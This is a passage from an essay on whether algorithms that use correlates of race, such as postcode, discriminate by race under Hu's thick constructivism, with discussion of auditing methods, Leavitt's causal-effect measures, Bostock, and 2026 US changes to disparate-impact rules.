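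A thick constructivist can reply that the rule itself is based on race. Suppose someone with a broken leg applies to Hellman's employer in a borrowed wheelchair. The employer turns her away under a rule about disability, although she is not disabled. Rules can also miss many members of the group they concern. A ban on hiring pregnant women is a rule about sex, even though most women who apply are not pregnant. Likewise, the postcode rule can be about race even though it penalises 200 white applicants and spares 200 Black ones.

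This is a good reply, but it weakens what an individual can claim. A Black applicant from Northside and her white neighbour can both say that the bank rejected them under a race-based rule. To show that the bank wronged them differently, the Black applicant needs a further premise, perhaps that the rule adds to disadvantages she already has because of her race.

### Mistaken perceptions

Singh and Wodak's argument from mistaken perceptions implies that the victim's actual race doesn't explain racial discrimination, even when the discriminator is right about it. On their view, racial attitudes explain the discrimination, much as beliefs about witches explain witch trials even though there were no witches.

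The argument is persuasive, though a thick constructivist might reply that a mistake everyone shares has more effect than one employer's error. If everyone takes a man to have Black ancestors and treats him accordingly throughout his life, he occupies the position, and it is hard to see what more Hu's definition would require for him to be Black. This reply doesn't cover the single mistaken employer. For that case, Mossé and colleagues suggest that the victim's actual race still affects in what way the act is wrong, and how seriously.

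The objection is weaker against Hu's argument about algorithms. Hu starts from a theory of race and draws a conclusion about discrimination, whereas Singh and Wodak attack the opposite inference, from racial discrimination to the existence of races. Their explanation also needs someone with racial attitudes, and the bank's model has none. A defender could point to the attitudes of the landlords and officials who segregated the city, but those explain why postcode correlates with race rather than what the model does with postcode. Someone who explains all racial discrimination by attitudes may deny that the model discriminates by race. Anyone unsatisfied with that answer has a reason to look for an account like Hu's.

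### Race as a reason

Hu discusses the phrase "on the basis of" in *Race, Reasons, and Acting on the Basis of Race (As a Reason)*, forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she asks what someone who considers race is considering, and what it is to act on that consideration. Thick constructivism answers the first question with an account of what race is. The second also requires a theory of reasons, and Hu argues that analyses of racial discrimination depend on both answers.

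The addition matters because people can act on something without knowing what it is. Someone who has never heard of hydrogen can order a glass of water, but she doesn't order it for its hydrogen. Similarly, a loan officer who marks down Northside applicants may act on part of what it is to be Black while thinking only about addresses. If acting on the basis of race requires the officer to take race as a reason, step 5 fails in her case, even if every earlier step is correct.

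For the bank's model, "basis" naturally means the inputs that determine the score, which makes Step 5 much easier to accept. But if the officer's basis is her reasons, the same postcode rule is based on race when the model applies it and not when she does. To avoid that result, a thick constructivist has to hold that people, too, can act on the basis of race without taking race as their reason.

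## What would the argument change in audits and in law?

A causal auditor changes an applicant's race, or a signal of it, and checks whether the score changes. An auditor who accepts thick constructivism asks which correlations the model relies on and whether they help make up a racial position, so the two auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

### Swapping names

Suppose an employer uses a language model to score CVs out of 100. A causal auditor takes 500 CVs and has the model score each one twice, once with a typically Black name and once with a typically white one, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with human employers. The average score is 71 for both sets of names, so the auditor reports that race has no direct effect.

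A thin constructivist can accept that report. A thick constructivist would accept only the numbers, which show that names don't affect the model's scores when the rest of the CV stays the same. Both versions of each CV have the same address, school and work history, so the test can't show whether the model takes points off for living in Northside. To find out, the auditor would have to vary those features too. She would then need evidence about the city, such as who lives where and what keeps them there, to judge whether the correlation with race is part of a racial position. She would also need racial data on applicants, and Abdu (2023), summarising work with Irene Pasquetto and Abigail Jacobs, points out that whether researchers detect discrimination depends on how they define the racial categories.

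If the names had produced a three-point gap, both auditors would object. But the thick constructivist might add that three points understates the problem, because it leaves out any points the model deducts for addresses and schools.

The outcome of a discrimination case can depend on which auditor the court listens to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann warn that if the effect of perceived race is the same as disparate treatment, studies that measure that effect can establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court. A study that finds no effect could then defeat a rejected applicant's case.

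Names also suggest more than race. In ratings that Leavitt uses, people judged "Josué" much more foreign than white-sounding names, somewhat more working-class and less likely to be Republican. These ratings come from people, but a language model may have learned similar associations from its training text. A causal auditor would see this as a flaw in the test and look for names that differ only in race. A thick constructivist could reply that by linking a name with foreignness and poverty, the model is responding to race in the way that matters.

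### Effects that don't hold all else equal

Leavitt treats thick constructivism as a possible starting point but denies that it rules out causal tests. On Leavitt's account, Hu and many of the researchers she criticises assume that an effect of race must be a difference between cases that are alike in every other respect. Hu concludes that no comparison of such cases can capture the effect of race as a social position, while Leavitt rejects the assumption.

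If descent determines a person's race, a researcher can pair Black or white with any address or criminal record. A white man arrested in Brownsville is unusual, but he is still white. So a researcher may compare a Black arrestee in Brownsville with a white arrestee on the Upper East Side, a rich and largely white part of Manhattan. The difference in how a given prosecutor would treat the two files is a causal effect, even though the files differ in more than race.

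Let *y*(*r*, *v*) be the average response to a file with race *r* (1 for Black, 0 for white) and other features *v*. The *all-else-equal effect* gives both races the same mix of other features, ρ:

all-else-equal effect = Σ<sub>v</sub> ρ(*v*) [*y*(1, *v*) − *y*(0, *v*)]

The *within-race effect* gives each race its own mix, *q*<sub>1</sub> or *q*<sub>0</sub>:

within-race effect = Σ<sub>v</sub> *q*<sub>1</sub>(*v*) *y*(1, *v*) − Σ<sub>v</sub> *q*<sub>0</sub>(*v*) *y*(0, *v*)

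Mixed effects fall between these extremes, holding some features fixed and letting others vary by race. Some health care research already works this way. It holds patients' health constant, because medical need justifies a difference in care, but lets income and education differ by race, because those don't justify one.

The obvious worry about confounding is that if the Black files come from poorer neighbourhoods, a researcher can't tell what the prosecutors are reacting to. Leavitt answers that "confounding" covers two separate problems. First, the prosecutors who read Black files may differ from those who read white files, perhaps because they work in more heavily policed districts. That would make any comparison unreliable, and random assignment prevents it. Second, race and neighbourhood are correlated within the files. Removing that correlation means choosing to estimate the all-else-equal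 effect, and doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

Researchers seldom defend that selection. Leavitt cites a review of conjoint experiments, in which respondents judge profiles assembled at random from a list of features. In 88 per cent of the articles reviewed, every value of a feature was equally likely to appear, and fewer than 4 per cent gave a theoretical reason for the probabilities they used.

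### A campaign experiment

Leavitt reanalyses an experiment by Zárate and colleagues (2024), who asked Hispanic adults across the United States to rate a fictitious state politician. Respondents read about either Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino, and heard a campaign speech. The speech was either all in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken in an American or a native accent. One actor made all the recordings, so the two candidates sounded the same. Respondents rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined trust, liking, feeling represented and willingness to vote for him.

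To find out how real candidates speak, Leavitt used data on Spanish-language advertisements from US House campaigns from 2010 to 2018. The table gives the average ratings in the two Spanish conditions and, in brackets, the share of real candidates in each group who used that accent.

| Candidate | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 (96%) | 0.63 (4%) |
| Hispanic | 0.49 (17%) | 0.62 (83%) |

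Across both groups, 48 per cent of the candidates used an American accent and 52 per cent a native one. Those shares are the common weights in the all-else-equal effect:

0.48 × (0.49 − 0.49) + 0.52 × (0.62 − 0.63) ≈ −0.01

The within-race effect weights each candidate's ratings by how candidates of that group actually speak:

(0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) ≈ 0.10

The first estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.03, so it is indistinguishable from zero. The second has an interval of 0.04 to 0.15. The same respondents' answers therefore show either no detectable preference for the Hispanic candidate or a clear one, depending on which estimate is used.

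Almost all of the 0.10 comes from accent. Respondents gave Josh Martin as much credit for native Spanish as they gave Josué Martínez. A thin constructivist will say that they rewarded good Spanish, which Hispanic candidates happen to speak more often. Leavitt replies that speaking this way may be part of being a Hispanic candidate. Respondents' perceptions of the candidates give this some support. When Josh Martin spoke native Spanish, 35 per cent took him to be Hispanic, compared with 8 per cent when he spoke English. But that shows only that accent is a sign of ethnicity, and a sign needn't be part of what it indicates. Leavitt grants that the data can't settle which effect to study.

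The zero also applies only to the speeches with some Spanish. When the speech was in English, respondents who perceived the candidate as Hispanic because of his name and description rated him 0.14 higher (0.08 to 0.20), although the recordings were the same.

### The same measures applied to the bank

These respondents were people, so applying Leavitt's effects to software is an inference. Software is easier to study in one respect, because an auditor can run the bank's model on both versions of an application, whereas a prosecutor's second reading of a file is influenced by the first.

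The all-else-equal effect of being Black on the bank's score is zero, because race is not an input. The postcode deduction lowers Black applicants' scores by 40 points on average and white applicants' by 10, so postcode contributes −30 points to the within-race effect. Suppose also that Black applicants earn $45,000 on average and white applicants $55,000, and that income does not differ between the districts within either race. The model adds two points per thousand dollars, so income contributes another −20, and the within-race effect is −50. A mixed effect that holds income fixed is −30.

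However, because the model ignores race, *y*(1, *v*) and *y*(0, *v*) are the same, and the within-race effect reduces to the difference between the average scores of Black and white applicants. Anyone bringing a disparate impact claim would already start from that difference. It also includes the effect of every correlate of race the model uses, so a penalty for buying lactose-free milk would count just as much as one for living in Northside.

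A thick constructivist should therefore prefer a mixed effect, which lets the features that help make up race vary and holds the others fixed. She might hold income fixed too, if she thinks lenders may fairly consider it. Leavitt allows for both choices, which answers the charge that thick constructivists have nothing to measure. But Hu and Leavitt agree that the auditor needs a theory of race, and a view about what lenders may consider, before she can choose the measure.

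### *Bostock* and the but-for test

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether employers who fire people for being gay or transgender act "because of" sex under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The Court used a *but-for test*, which involves changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Sex doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex is a but-for cause of his firing.

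Critics objected that this comparison changes sexual orientation as well as sex, and the test itself doesn't specify what to hold fixed.

Hellman recounts that some philosophy professors had offered the Court a way to avoid this problem. They suggested that sex, as the law protects it, includes sexual orientation and gender identity. The Court reached its result without adopting their suggestion, which resembles Hu's claim about race.

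The bank would do well under the test as courts would probably apply it, because changing a Northside applicant's race but not her address would leave her score the same. Her lawyer could argue that the comparison should let her address change too, because living in a place like Northside is part of being Black in this city. But a court might fear that this argument would make every rule with unequal effects a rule about race.

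The reasoning in *Bostock* gives the bank a second defence. The Court imagined a job application with a box for gay applicants to tick, and observed that nobody could write instructions for the box without mentioning sex. The bank could argue that its postcode rule is different, because the rule can be stated without mentioning race. To answer this, a thick constructivist would first have to persuade the court of her theory, on which a rule can be about race even if its wording isn't.

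### From disparate impact to disparate treatment

In the abstract, Hu claims "considerable ramifications" for our understanding of discrimination but names no legal doctrine. The legal consequences discussed here are inferences from Hu's conclusion that acting on certain correlations is acting on race.

The most direct change would be that some cases of disparate impact would become cases of disparate treatment. A court that accepted Hu's view could treat the postcode model's 50-point deduction as a racial rule, and a claimant might not have to prove a bad motive. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead. The Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination even if the company meant well, because the policy itself classified workers by sex. A claimant could argue that the postcode rule classifies applicants by race in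 the same way.

Courts have been reluctant to accept arguments of this kind. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* reports that courts have described location and ancestry as proxies for race in some cases, but declined to recognise discrimination by proxy when the feature was a pending criminal charge or a hairstyle strongly associated with one race.

A larger obstacle is that the law accepts few justifications for discrimination by race. Thick constructivists need such justifications, since income looks like part of a racial position and lenders have good reasons to consider it. Title VII lets employers justify limiting some jobs to one sex, but it has no such exception for race. If a court held that checking income was disparate treatment by race, it would have to forbid ordinary credit checks or invent a new defence for them.

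Hellman's approach makes that less likely, because a lender's use of income probably doesn't send the demeaning message that using race would. Hellman thinks a penalty for attending a women's college plainly sends such a message. The postcode case is less clear, but the history of redlining is well enough known to give lending by postcode a racial meaning.

The philosophers Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubt that the two legal categories are enough. They argue that some algorithmic discrimination by proxy is neither direct nor indirect, in a paper that McGill University announced in *Hugo Cossette Lefebvre Co-Authors New Paper in Journal of Ethics* (2025). "Direct" and "indirect" are the terms used outside the United States for roughly the same distinction.

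### Disparate impact in late 2026

The federal retreat from disparate impact extends beyond lending to employment. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the disparate impact rules of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. The EEOC enforces Title VII. According to the extract in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), the Office contrasted those rules with a narrower use of statistics to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, where unequal results create liability only if they strongly suggest intent.

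On that narrower view, the postcode model would probably not be found discriminatory. The deduction came from a training procedure, so the gap in scores is poor evidence that anyone at the bank meant to exclude Black applicants. Hu instead uses statistics to show what race is, so her argument doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

Other departments have also changed their rules. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its disparate impact regulation (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July, and now counts a school policy with unequal effects as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services has made a similar change to its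 rules for organisations that receive federal money (KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should screen applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Arrest records are among the features critics most often call a proxy for race.

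National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the June opinion doesn't amend Title VII and leaves private disparate impact claims and claims under state law in place. But the opinion has made employers less sure whether to keep testing hiring tools for unequal results, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes. An employer that stops testing may still face a private lawsuit, and will know less about what its software does.

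Hu's argument would be a poor replacement for what the agencies have dropped. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the test for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is whether it measures what the job requires. A claimant can argue that a device fails this test without a theory of race, whereas under Hu's approach the claimant would first have to convince a judge that an address is part of what it is to be Black.

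### Measures to raise diversity

The same reasoning could threaten policies that Hu's readers may want to defend. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court stopped universities from favouring applicants by race. A university might instead favour applicants whose parents didn't finish college, partly because this would admit more Black and Latino students. In *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* (2024), Hellman argues that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection makes two separate commitments, against treating people differently by race and against government action intended to harm. A neutral preference adopted to increase diversity seems to violate neither.

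But if the preference is itself based on race, as thick constructivism may imply, a public university would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US constitutional law.

The federal government has already moved in this direction without a theory of race. In July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told organisations that receive federal funds that neutral criteria, including "geographic targeting", are unlawful if an organisation uses them as proxies to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. Bondi's test depends on intention, so it would cover the university's preference but not the bank's accidental use of postcodes, whereas Hu's argument would cover both.

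*Students for Fair Admissions* also allows universities to consider how race has affected an individual applicant's life. Hellman is puzzled about when doing so counts as acting on race in the forbidden sense. A thick constructivist would find this even harder to decide, because on that view some of the experiences an applicant might describe are part of what it is to have a race.

One response is to stop treating all uses of race as equally suspect. A thick constructivist could say that the law should forbid rules that deepen a subordinate position and allow rules that relieve it. That fits Hu's account well, since hierarchy can be part of the position itself. But *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* observes that the "colourblind" approach now dominant in US law treats both kinds of rule alike. Another response is to deny that every use of race needs special justification. *Race-Aware Algorithms*,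 in the *California Law Review*, argues against presuming that algorithms that consider race must meet the standards for affirmative action. That position would help a bank that uses racial data to find and remove the postcode penalty.

### Who decides what belongs to race?

Courts once decided openly which features made someone a member of a race. Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, applied for citizenship when the law restricted it to white people and people of African descent. An appeal court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood" born in Punjab was white. The Court ruled that he was not, and treated this as common knowledge.

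*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* opens with that case because it argues that programmers now make similar decisions with less scrutiny. A programmer who deletes postcode but keeps income has in effect decided, usually by intuition, which features are racial. The article agrees with Hu that race and its so-called proxies help to constitute each other, and it criticises two technical methods that try to avoid the question of which features are racial.

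The first method removes from each input whatever part race predicts. This requires a column recording each person's race, separate from the proxies. But institutions have long used features such as ancestry, language and residence to decide which race to record, so the column is partly based on those proxies. The second method ignores the inputs and compares outcomes between races. The programmer must then decide how large a gap is acceptable, and may treat some of the inequality as a natural difference between races.

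Hu concludes that the choice is political and needs legal regulation. Her theory would give regulators a more definite question than "Is this a proxy?", but they would still have to decide which regularities make up a racial position. A bank that made this decision for itself would have an interest in including only a few.
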